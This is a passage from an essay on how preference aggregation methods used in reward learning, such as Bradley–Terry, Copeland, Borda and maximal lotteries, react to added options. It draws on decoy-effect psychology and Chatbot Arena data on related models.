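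There are also near-copies of A, B and C. C′, the near-copy of C, has slightly less of the first feature than C and a tiny bit more of the second. Every judge prefers C′ to C, the majority because they care a lot about the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. But the fitted model gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight near zero, so C scores higher than C′. Ranking these two in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the fitting error, because their scores are so close. Changing the weights enough to correct the order would make the predictions for A, B and C worse, and the differences among those three are much larger.

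If C and C′ were the only responses, the same method would rank them correctly. Adding the other four reverses their order, even though every judge agrees on which is better. This reversal violates unanimity but not independence of inessential expansions, because A becomes the majority's favourite, which makes the additions essential.

The methods in this family also fail a condition about majorities. Ge and colleagues say that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the features allow the reward model to express it, the method should return that ranking. These methods sometimes do not. Counting only which side won each pair, and not by how much, fixes this failure. But Ge and colleagues proved that every rule that uses linear rewards and only the direction of each majority violates unanimity in some cases.

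They then constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response that wins the most pairwise majorities among those the features allow in that position, and it never places a response above one that everybody prefers to it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) finds rewards that satisfy both conditions by writing the conditions as constraints in a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. Both methods improve on the standard fit. The majority condition keeps A above B when D is added, provided that the features allow the ranking A, B, D, Z, because that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. But the condition does not apply when no ranking agrees with every majority, and an inessential addition can cause this, so a rule can satisfy both conditions and still reorder two old responses.

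### Deciding each pair by majority

The simplest way to keep D from moving A below B is to compare A and B directly and ignore the other responses. Three of the five annotators prefer A to B, so A ranks above B whether or not D is included. This rule, pairwise majority, satisfies Arrow's condition and therefore also the weaker axiom, independence of inessential expansions.

Pairwise majority does not always produce a ranking. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses in which two-thirds of judges prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. No set of scores fits these votes. Each majority requires a score gap of log 2, so the gaps around the cycle would have to total 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle of any three scores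 add up to zero.

It is less clear how often this happens with real annotators. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result that the chance of a cycle somewhere in the pooled preferences approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. But this must depend on the number of responses and how people's preferences vary, because if people rank just three responses at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as more people are added.

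Some developers label each pair with the majority's choice, discard the size of the majority, and then train as usual. Halpern and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats by majority. In the five-annotator example, A beats three responses, B beats two and D beats one, so A stays first. Discarding the margins helps here because B's unanimous win over D no longer raises its score more than a narrow win would.

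The Copeland rule can still fail. Take three judges and four responses:

| Judge | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | A | E |
| 2 | E | C | A | B |
| 3 | A | B | C | E |

Without C, A beats both B and E by two votes to one, and B beats E, so the Copeland ranking is A, then B, then E. Adding C creates a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three also beat E, so they have two wins each and tie for first place. No judge ranks C best or worst, and two of the three judges still prefer A to B, but A no longer ranks above B.

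### Maximal lotteries

When there is a cycle, any definite winner loses to something by majority. A maximal lottery avoids naming a definite winner by giving each response a probability. Suppose one person proposes a lottery and an opponent proposes another. They draw one response from each, and compare the two by the number of judges who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if this difference is zero or positive on average against every possible opponent:

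Σ p(x) × q(y) × M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every lottery q

Here p is the maximal lottery, M(x, y) is the margin by which judges prefer x to y, and the sum covers all pairs of responses. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it all the probability. If three responses form a cycle with equal margins, each gets one third.

The idea suits language models, which can give different answers to the same question. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to do well against rival models in direct comparisons, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this amounts to training it toward a maximal lottery. When they used a method from this family in the colour experiment, the trained model answered blue nearly every time, whether or not green was an option. When they simulated a three-way cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with a reward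 model settled on green.

In voting theory, clones are options that every judge ranks with no other option between them, though they need not be identical. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, note that adding clones leaves the probabilities of all the other options unchanged under maximal lotteries. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and get one third each, splitting B into two clones leaves A and C with one third each. B's third goes to whichever clone the majority prefers.

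Yet maximal lotteries still fail with the three judges in the table. Without C, A beats both B and E, so A has probability 1. Adding C, which is inessential, creates a cycle among A, B and C with equal margins, so each gets probability one third and A is tied with B. Brandl and Brandt note that there is only one maximal lottery when the number of judges is odd, so we can't avoid this failure by choosing a different one.

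This change is easy to defend as a decision about what the model should answer. Two of the three judges prefer C to A, so always answering A would be strange once C is available. The change is harder to defend as a ranking of A and B. B has caught up with A because B beats C and A does not, although the judges' preference between A and B has not changed.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which seems to contradict this. They rely on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt about how a group compares one lottery with another. The comparison between A for certain and B for certain depends only on the judges' preferences between those two, and A wins it with or without C. Adding C changes which lottery does well against all the others. The comparisons can also form a cycle, so they aren't a ranking in the sense that Sprumont's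 axiom requires.

The protection against clones is also narrower than it sounds. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can affect the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 51 of 100 judges prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. Someone then adds A′, a near-copy of A that 51 judges prefer to A. For 98 of the judges, A and A′ are both above B or both below it. The other two rank A above B and B above A′. Because of those two judges, B beats A′ by 51 to 49, which completes a cycle and raises B's probability from zero to one third.

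Choosing a judge at random and using that judge's favourite would avoid these problems. An inessential addition is never a judge's sole favourite, so with strict rankings the probabilities would stay the same. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers cannot do this with ordinary preference data, because they cannot tell from votes on pairs how many judges put each response first. For example, every pair is tied if half the judges rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair is also tied if half rank B, A, C and the other half rank C, A, B, but A has half of the first places in the first case and none in the second. Kim and colleagues work out which shares of first places are consistent with the votes and choose probabilities close to them.

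Adding up 0–1 normalised utilities, as in relative utilitarianism, satisfies the axiom, but it needs information that rankings don't contain. In the five-annotator example, suppose the two annotators who prefer B value A at 0.5. If the other three value B at 0.9, B wins by 4.7 to 4. If they value B at 0.3, A wins by 4 to 2.9. D has no effect on the result in either case, but the rankings are the same in both, so we can't tell from them which result is right.

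### Using a clone to test a rule

Adding an exact copy of an existing response can quickly show that a rule violates the axiom. A copy is always an inessential addition, so the rule fails if the order of the other responses changes.

Borda fails this test. Suppose five judges rank four responses A, B, D, Z, and two rank them B, D, A, Z. A has 5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 17 points and B has 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16. Now add an exact copy of D. A has 5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 22 points and B has 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23, so B takes the lead. The copy adds no information, but Borda counts the judges' opinion of D twice. Bradley–Terry fitted to all pairs equally often fails in the same way.

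I chose a copy of D because every judge ranks D in the middle. If a survey does not allow ties, a judge may put a copy of their favourite above the original, and the copy looks like a new best response. A copy of a middle response stays in the middle whichever way the judge breaks the tie.

Passing the test does not show that a rule satisfies the axiom. Maximal lotteries pass the test but violate the axiom with the three judges above. Halpern and colleagues describe how to repair Bradley–Terry's treatment of near-copies by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. But D in the original example need not resemble the other responses. If all four are equally distinctive, they get equal weights, and B still overtakes A.

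Handling clones well also has a drawback. If two groups of judges vote separately and both choose A, it seems reasonable that A should still be chosen when they vote together. Brandl and Brandt prove that a rule can satisfy both this condition and independence of clones, in the wider sense used in voting theory, only if it uses lotteries. Maximal lotteries satisfy both. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) presents them as one possible way to settle an eighteenth-century argument. The condition about merging groups is characteristic of Borda's method, while Condorcet's idea was to choose the option that beats all others.

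### When the other responses carry information

There are serious arguments for Borda, and some of them depend on the sensitivity that the axiom forbids, so the reversals above may not be the mistakes they appear to be.

*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) surveys more than forty results that single out a scoring rule by its properties. In one of the best known, H. Peyton Young showed that Borda is the only way to choose winners from rankings that satisfies four conditions: it treats all options alike, it respects the agreement of separate groups, as above, it chooses the judge's favourite when there is only one judge, and it makes all the options win when every pair is tied. Each condition seems harmless and none is about adding an option, but anyone who accepts all four has to accept the reversal of A and B.

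A more direct defence is that other responses help to measure how strongly a judge prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across judges, where its percentile for each judge is the share of responses on the menu that the judge considers worse, counting ties as half. In the five-annotator example, the two annotators who prefer B put D between B and A, while the three who prefer A put nothing between A and B. This is weak evidence that the two feel more strongly.

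Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A minority badly need this information. If the only comparison is between responses that mention the grant and responses that don't, the majority wins and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

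Suppose five students rank a response with the grant information (P), one without it (N) and a useless one (Z). Four students rank them N, P, Z from best to worst, and the fifth ranks them P, N, Z. Borda gives N 9 points and P 6. We now add four inessential responses, which the first four students place between P and Z and the fifth places between P and N. N now has 4 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 25 points, and P has 4 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 26. P wins because the fifth student now ranks N five places below P instead of one, while the other four still rank P one place below N.

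Most people would probably prefer this result, but the axiom forbids it. That doesn't mean the axiom undervalues the fifth student, because normalised utilities would show how strong that student's preference is from the start, without the four extra responses. The axiom becomes a problem when we have only a ranking and no utilities.

But Borda would give the same result if the four added responses were near-copies of one another, even though near-copies would be much weaker evidence. Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on where the extra responses came from. If they are a random sample from some fixed range of possible responses, the average percentiles stabilize as the sample grows, and one more response makes little difference. If a developer picked them, or one model produced most of them, the percentiles partly reflect the developer's choices or the model's habits.

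Even with a well-chosen menu, rankings do not measure utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the order of average utility in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the Borda order matches that order under certain conditions, for instance if judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same bell curve for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition, because opinions about P vary far more than opinions about an ordinary response. The four extra responses moved P into first place, but P would have won by the same one point if the fifth student had cared only slightly about the grant and ranked everything the same way.

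## How other options change one person's judgement

In the Borda and Bradley–Terry examples, each judge's preferences stayed fixed and only the collective ranking changed. But an added option can also change one person's preferences. Since the 1960s, psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how a third option affects a person's choice between two others, and they have repeatedly found three effects. Most of the experiments used consumer products or gambles, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge text.

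Two conditions help to tell the effects apart. One is Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options are the same on every menu. The other is regularity, under which adding an option never makes anyone more likely to choose an option that was already there:

P(A chosen from the larger menu) ≤ P(A chosen from the smaller menu)

Regularity is a weaker condition than Luce's axiom, so any chooser who breaks regularity also breaks the axiom. But a chooser can break the axiom without breaking regularity. If a new option takes all its choices from A and none from B, the odds between A and B change, which breaks the axiom. Regularity still holds because neither A nor B is chosen more often than before.

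### Similarity

In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell a version of Gerard Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce's axiom that uses three recordings. A music lover usually picks Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over a Debussy quartet. Someone then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The two Beethoven recordings split the choices the first one used to get, so the Debussy becomes the most likely pick.

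Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects describes how this could happen in one person's head. The chooser attends to a feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, and eliminates every option without it. The process repeats until one option remains. Suppose "by Beethoven" has a weight of 3 and "by Debussy" a weight of 2. With one recording of each, the listener picks Beethoven 60% of the time. With two Beethoven recordings, the listener still picks Beethoven 60% of the time, so each of the two gets 30% and the Debussy recording stays at 40%.

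Luce's axiom would require the first Beethoven recording to keep its 3 to 2 lead over the Debussy. If the two Beethoven recordings are equally attractive, each would be chosen 37.5% of the time and the Debussy 25%. Regularity holds in the example because adding the second Beethoven recording did not make either original option more likely to be chosen. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, cite an earlier experiment with gambles in which people also broke Luce's axiom but satisfied regularity.

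The similarity effect can occur even when nobody changes their mind. If 60 of 100 listeners with fixed tastes prefer the Beethoven to the Debussy, adding a second recording of the Beethoven can split those 60 votes so that the Debussy wins with 40. Rieskamp and colleagues point out that some economic models attribute the effect to such differences between people, while Tversky attributed it to shifts of attention within one person. Counts of first choices can't distinguish these explanations. But if the 100 listeners had ranked all three recordings, 60 would still have put both Beethovens above the Debussy. The effect is therefore mainly a risk for data in which judges name only their favourite of several responses.

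### Attraction

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the one general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber and colleagues disconfirmed it five years later. They gave 153 business students choices in six product categories, describing each option by two attributes. In one example, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its competitor costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70, so neither is better on both attributes. They then added a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The first beer (the target) dominates this decoy because it costs the same and has a higher rating, but the competitor does not, because it costs more than the decoy.

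Adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices by 9.2 percentage points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoys. The target gained in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. These gains violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never increases another option's share.

These comparisons were between groups of students, so to see whether individuals changed their minds, Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. Excluding the few times a student chose a decoy, 109 of 541 choices changed. In 69 of those, the student had picked the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was gone, and in the other 40 the student had done the opposite. If the decoy had no effect, about as many choices should change in each direction, so most of the 109 look like ordinary inconsistency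 and only the surplus of 29 suggests that the decoy had an effect. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers, which would make the true effect larger.

The cause is less clear. One idea is that people count how often each option beats another on price or quality. Without a decoy, the two beers have one win each. When a decoy at $2.20 with a quality of 40 is added, the target has three wins, because it beats the competitor on price and the decoy on both price and quality. The competitor has two, because it beats each of the others on quality. This is a Borda count with the two attributes as the voters, so the preferences of a person who chooses this way are sensitive to extra options in the same way the Borda count is.

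The results do not fit that idea well. With the decoy at $1.80 and 40, the target and the competitor have two wins each, so the decoy shouldn't help the target. But decoys of that kind raised the target's share by 13 points, while decoys that were worse than the target on both attributes raised it by 8. Another idea is that the decoy stretches the quality scale, so that the competitor's 20-point advantage looks smaller. If so, a decoy with a quality of 30 should have worked better than one with 40, but it did not.

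Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggested that people who are torn between two options look for a reason they could defend. "It is plainly better than that one" is a good reason because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Simonson tested this on 372 students. Some expected to remain anonymous, and the others expected their choices to appear under their names in a booklet for the class to evaluate. Across both groups, 31% chose a $1.90 beer when it had only one competitor. Its share rose to 43% when the choices included a decoy that it dominated, and fell to 19% when they included a decoy that the competitor dominated. For beers and cars, changing which option dominated the decoy shifted an option's share by about 17 points more among students who expected an audience. Annotators whose supervisors check their work may be in a similar position.

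### Compromise

Simonson also showed that people are drawn to whichever option is in the middle. In the clearest case, students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corroding and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. Some students also read about an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, and 66% of them chose the 12-hour battery. Others read instead about an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, and 60% of them chose the 14-hour one. The unavailable battery changed which of the other two most students chose.

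Across five kinds of product, an option's share averaged 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle than when it was at one end. Simonson had predicted that this effect, too, would be stronger for students who expected an audience, but the difference was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant. The reason-based explanation therefore has better support for the attraction effect than for the compromise effect.

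The compromise effect breaks Luce's axiom because adding an option at one end raises the middle option's share relative to the option at the other end. It need not break regularity, since the new option may take enough choices from the middle one to cancel the gain. That can't happen if the new option is unavailable. When students could choose between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition, half chose the nearer one. When the page also described a shabbier apartment 1 mile away that was no longer available, 66% chose the one 6 miles away. This increase breaks regularity if an option that nobody can choose counts as part of the menu.

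### Which of these additions are inessential

If a menu contains only A and B and a person prefers A, then A is their best option and B their worst. A third option is inessential for that person only if they rank it between A and B or equal to one of them.

Most decoys fail this test. Call the target A and the competitor B. Anyone who prefers B ranks A second, and the decoy is worse than A, so it becomes their new worst option. For someone who prefers A, the decoy is inessential if they rank it above B. A student who cares mainly about price, for example, might rank a $2.20 beer with a quality of 50 below A at $1.80 and above B at $2.60. But the attraction effect comes from people who would otherwise have chosen B, and the decoy is the new worst option in their original ranking.

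The options that create a compromise are usually essential too. Each step along the row of batteries adds two hours of life and two percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks an extra hour is worth more than an extra point of risk will rank the 16-hour battery first, and someone who thinks the opposite will rank it last. Only a person whose trade-off changes from one step to the next could rank it between the other two, such as someone who wants more than 12 hours but considers 16 excessive.

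By contrast, a near-copy such as the second recording of the Eighth ties with the first recording or comes very close. A copy that ties exactly is always inessential, and one that differs slightly is essential only for listeners who like it a little more than their previous favourite or a little less than their previous least favourite.

| Effect | What someone adds | Luce's axiom | Regularity | Is the addition inessential? |
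|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A near-copy of one option | Broken | Holds | Yes for an exact tie, and often for a near-copy |
| Attraction | An option that only one of the others dominates | Broken | Broken | Not for anyone who prefers the competitor |
| Compromise | An option more extreme than one of the others | Broken | Sometimes broken | Rarely |

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents all three effects in the same way, as amounts that the other options on the menu add to or subtract from an option's utility. This is convenient for prediction, but it hides the difference in the last column. Many of the best-known demonstrations that menus change people's judgements involve essential additions, to which independence of inessential expansions does not apply. The clearest inessential addition is a near-copy, which can change the choice shares without anyone changing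 their mind. So the classic experiments are weak evidence that a middling response would alter a judge's preference between the responses on either side of it.

### Ratings can move when preferences do not

A middling response can still change the numbers that judges write down. According to range–frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed, a rating depends partly on where an item lies between the lowest and highest items shown, and partly on its rank among them. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives the formula as

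J = wR + (1 − w)F

R = (s − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

F = (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

Here s is the item's value to the judge, r is its rank counting from the bottom, and N is the number of items on the menu. The weight w is about 0.5 in experiments.

If s is a utility, R is the 0–1 normalised utility that Sprumont's axiom leads to. F is the share of the other items that the judge ranks lower, which equals one judge's Borda count divided by its maximum. Adding an item inside the range changes F but not R.

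Go back to the five annotators whose utilities we added up earlier. Three of them value A, B and Z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and two value them at 0.5, 1 and 0. Someone adds a response M, which the three value at 0.3 and the two at 0.7. M is nobody's best or worst. Suppose all five rate responses by the formula, with w = 0.5. The three always give A a rating of 1, and the two always give B a rating of 1. The other ratings change:

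| Rating | Range part (R) | Rank part (F) | Rating (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, from each of the three, without M | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B, from each of the three, with M | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| A, from each of the two, without M | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, from each of the two, with M | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

When M is added, the sum of A's ratings falls from 4.00 to 3.83 and the sum of B's rises from 3.65 to 3.90, so B overtakes A.

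No annotator's order has changed, and it can't under this formula, because an item with a higher value has both a higher R and a higher F. Yet adding up the ratings violates independence of inessential expansions, even though adding up normalised utilities satisfies it. Rescaling each annotator's ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because they already do. This matters whenever judges rate several responses on one screen and someone averages the ratings, as one might with the sliders in PRISM.

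Asking judges to choose between pairs avoids this problem because it preserves each judge's order. But how often an option is chosen still depends on what it is paired with. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which people chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the results of one varied by about 5 cents and those of the other by about 50. When the alternative was a sure loss of 1 cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk one 56% of the time. When it was a sure gain of 1 cent, the figures were 30% and 50%. The low-risk gamble therefore looks better than the high-risk one when each is paired with the sure loss, but worse when each is paired with the sure gain.

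A difference of 1 cent is easy to notice beside a spread of 5 cents and hard to notice beside a spread of 50, so choices about the high-risk gamble stay close to even. Something similar could happen if one response gets much the same reaction from everybody and another divides opinion. If the two are ranked by how often each beats a third response, their order might then depend on which third response is used.

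### How robust the attraction effect is

The attraction effect looked secure for about thirty years, and experimenters reported it in frogs, honeybees and slime moulds. Several later studies then found weak, inconsistent or reversed effects. *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, by Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, cites two such papers from 2014, one by Frederick and colleagues and one by Yang and Lynn. The effect tended to disappear when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for its quality.

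Huber and colleagues replied in the same year that the effect has preconditions. It should be weak or absent if people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, don't notice that one option dominates the decoy, differ a lot in how they weigh the attributes, or particularly like or dislike the decoy. These preconditions are reasonable, but they narrow the claim a good deal. The original design met some of them, and it used two numbers per product so that dominance was easy to see. In 2021, according to Rath and colleagues, a team that met all of the preconditions with real films as the options found an effect of precisely zero.

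Other experimenters had found the attraction effect reversed when people judged the areas of rectangles in a triangular layout. Rath and colleagues think those decoys were faulty. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, the target dominates the decoy but the competitor does not, because it is narrower than the decoy. But a person comparing areas sees 50, 50 and 40, so the decoy is smaller than both. Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes for which people could easily tell that the target beat the decoy but had more trouble telling whether the competitor did. With the stars they found an attraction effect in the triangular layout, and with rectangles they found no overall effect in either direction.

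This makes the failures easier to understand, though it is a little worrying that each round of failures has produced another precondition. The effect can also appear without numbers. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), which found the effect in two older OpenAI models, mentions a 1999 experiment in which it appeared when people assessed job candidates on video. Simonson cites work in which explaining more fully what the attribute values meant reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

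Chatbot responses, like films and unlike beers described by a price and a score, differ in many ways at once, and it is seldom obvious that one is at least as good as another in every respect. I therefore expect decoys to influence people reading ordinary responses less than they influenced Huber's students. The most likely exception is a response that repeats another almost word for word and adds a mistake, because the reader can easily see which is better.

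### When it is reasonable to change one's mind

Amartya Sen argued in papers from 1993 and 1997 that it is often sensible to change your preference between two options when the menu changes. In one of his examples, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may prefer to go home. You like tea as much as before, but you have learned something about your host from the offer of cocaine.

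Huber and colleagues also mention two cases in which the menu matters even though it carries no new information. A woman in a small town may be less inclined to buy a hat if the shop has a second one like it, because a neighbour might buy the other. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish may order the second most expensive, and adding a dish that costs more than all the others changes which one that is. Both people violate regularity while following an understandable rule.

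Sen concluded that one cannot call a pattern of choices inconsistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. His tea example is the most relevant to judging responses. Suppose an annotator prefers a fluent answer to a tax question over a terse one. A third answer then works through the calculation and shows clearly that the fluent one applied the wrong rate. The annotator now rightly prefers the terse answer. A developer who restored the earlier preference for consistency would be training on a mistake.

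This defence doesn't cover every case. Buyers might learn something from a decoy beer, such as the range of quality on the market. But the problems Simonson gave his students already listed the range of each attribute across all brands on sale, and the students still showed both the attraction and the compromise effect. Also, if a judge learned something about two responses from seeing a third, the new preference should last after the third is removed, whereas a preference that came only from the contrast should fade.

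Near-copies can carry information too. If an annotator is unsure whether the answer to a sum is 42 or 47, and a second model independently gives 42, the annotator has good reason to move towards 42. If the second answer is another sample from the same model, the reason is weaker, because the model may have made the same mistake twice. An annotator who sees only the text usually can't tell whether the two answers came from the same model.

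## Evidence from people judging text

Developers release many closely related models, such as an updated version of a model or a smaller one from the same generation. Bakshi and colleagues used the many Chatbot Arena votes between such models to test how well Bradley–Terry scores predict people's choices between them. The better model wins more often than the scores predict. But a voter on Chatbot Arena sees only two responses, so the votes can't be used to test whether a third response would change anyone's preference. There is much less evidence about larger menus, and some of it concerns search results instead of chatbot responses.

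### Votes between related models

Before using any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes from one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log [ P(A beats B) ÷ P(B beats A) ] = k × [ s(A) − s(B) ]

For unrelated models, k is 1, which gives the ordinary formula. When k is above 1, the higher-scoring model wins more often than that formula predicts. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. The scores and multipliers were estimated together from 1.14 million votes that picked a winner, and the analysis was repeated on a smaller set of votes from April to July 2025.

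| Relation | Example | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

The two Llama 3 models from the product-rule example illustrate what the multiplier measures. Their results against other models imply a 60.3% win rate, which is a log-odds of 0.42. In their direct votes the win rate was 64.7%, a log-odds of 0.61, which is 1.45 times as large. With 7,797 votes, the standard error of the observed share is about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Other pairs have far fewer votes. For example, the scores give yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large,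 and it won 65% of 229 votes.

The result also holds without fitting a multiplier. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against those opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied log-odds, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that Bradley–Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

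The 2025 votes are weaker evidence because there are only a thirteenth as many. Together, the three multipliers would be unlikely if Bradley–Terry were correct (p = 0.004), but none is convincing alone. They are consistent with the earlier multipliers and come from newer models.

All these estimates leave out ties, which are more common between related models. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. So people often see no difference between two near-copies, but when they pick one, they pick the better model more reliably than the scores predict.

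The treatment of ties matters most for versions. Their multiplier is 1.21 in a model that includes every tie and 1.43 in one that includes only plain ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena does, lowers the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, partly because half-wins pull a pair's result towards even and relatives tie more often. The effect remains under each method, but 1.37 is near the upper end of the estimates for versions.

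### Why relatives are easier to tell apart

One explanation goes back to Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people compare things. A response's appeal varies from vote to vote because prompts and voters differ. Suppose the larger of two language models is more appealing by 0.5 on average, and each one's appeal has a standard deviation of 1. If the two appeals are independent and normally distributed, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the larger model wins 64% of the votes.

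Related models tend to do well and badly together. A voter who dislikes bullet points, for instance, may mark both of them down. If their appeal has a correlation of 0.47, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.03 and the larger model wins 69% of the votes. The average difference is still 0.5, but there is less variation to hide it. In general,

k = √[ (1 − ρ₀) ÷ (1 − ρ) ]

where ρ is the correlation between the related models and ρ₀ is the correlation between unrelated ones. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47 if unrelated models have no correlation at all, and to 0.63 if theirs is 0.3.

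If shared writing habits cause the effect, then how similarly two models write should predict it at least as well as whether they belong to the same family. Bakshi and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between the two responses in each vote, giving rare words more weight. In the 2025 data, each standard deviation increase in similarity multiplied k by 1.12, and family labels added almost nothing to the prediction beyond wording similarity. In a 2024 sample, the labels still helped, and similar formatting, especially the use of lists, predicted the effect slightly better than similar wording did. In both samples, similarity of meaning was a worse predictor than similarity of wording or format.

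This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Two models that happened to get many coding prompts will look more alike for that reason, and the analysis does not separate this effect from a real family resemblance. We also cannot tell from the votes whether the variation is within each voter or between voters, because the calculation is the same if every voter has fixed tastes and the voters differ from one another.

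### Checks and other datasets

Timing could affect these results, because Chatbot Arena shows a new model often just after its launch, frequently against its predecessor, and the models and voters change over time. But giving every model a separate score for each week left the multipliers almost the same, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that joined within two weeks of each other should share any launch effect, but their multiplier was 0.99.

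The choice of prompts does not explain the effect either. The version multiplier stayed between 1.31 and 1.44 when Bakshi and colleagues used only English prompts, only coding prompts or only the first turn of each conversation, among other subsets. It was lower for the hardest and easiest prompts, at 1.29 and 1.20. To test whether relatives were good at the same things, they also sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a score for each topic. The multipliers rose slightly, but relatives could still share strengths within these broad topics.

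Chatbot Arena does not choose its pairs of models purely at random, so a dataset with planned pairings would be a better test. One such dataset, MultiPref (2025), compares each pair of its six models about 500 times, and two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. The multiplier for its one pair of sizes is 1.47, but the interval runs from 0.83 to 2.37. MultiPref has too few related models to settle the question.

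The most closely related responses are two from the same model to the same prompt, and such pairs are common in reward-model training. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 177,467 human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. Pairs from one model had a multiplier of 1.17, but only 1.02 in the portion meant for training reward models. Among pairs of model-written summaries, k was also lower when the two were more alike in meaning, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They call this test inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether the leaderboard effect carries over to reward models.

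The Arena result is solid. One score per model does not predict how people choose between related models, and the error is in a predictable direction. A lab that relies on these scores to compare its new version with its old one therefore gets a less accurate comparison, but it can avoid the problem by collecting direct votes between the two versions.

### Several responses on one screen

The PRISM dataset comes closer to testing menu-dependence, because participants rated up to four responses on one screen. The researchers drew the models for each opening prompt at random from a pool of 21, so whether a menu contained two related models depended largely on chance. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 7,990 of these menus, rated by 1,396 people.

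They first checked whether people rate related models alike. Because some models get higher ratings than others, they compared each rating with that model's average, then looked at whether a participant who rated one response unusually high also rated the others high. Even the ratings of unrelated models had a correlation of 0.14, since some prompts and some participants produce high ratings for everything. The correlation was higher for related models, especially versions of the same model. Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 had produced identical text in 25 menus, but removing those menus made little difference.

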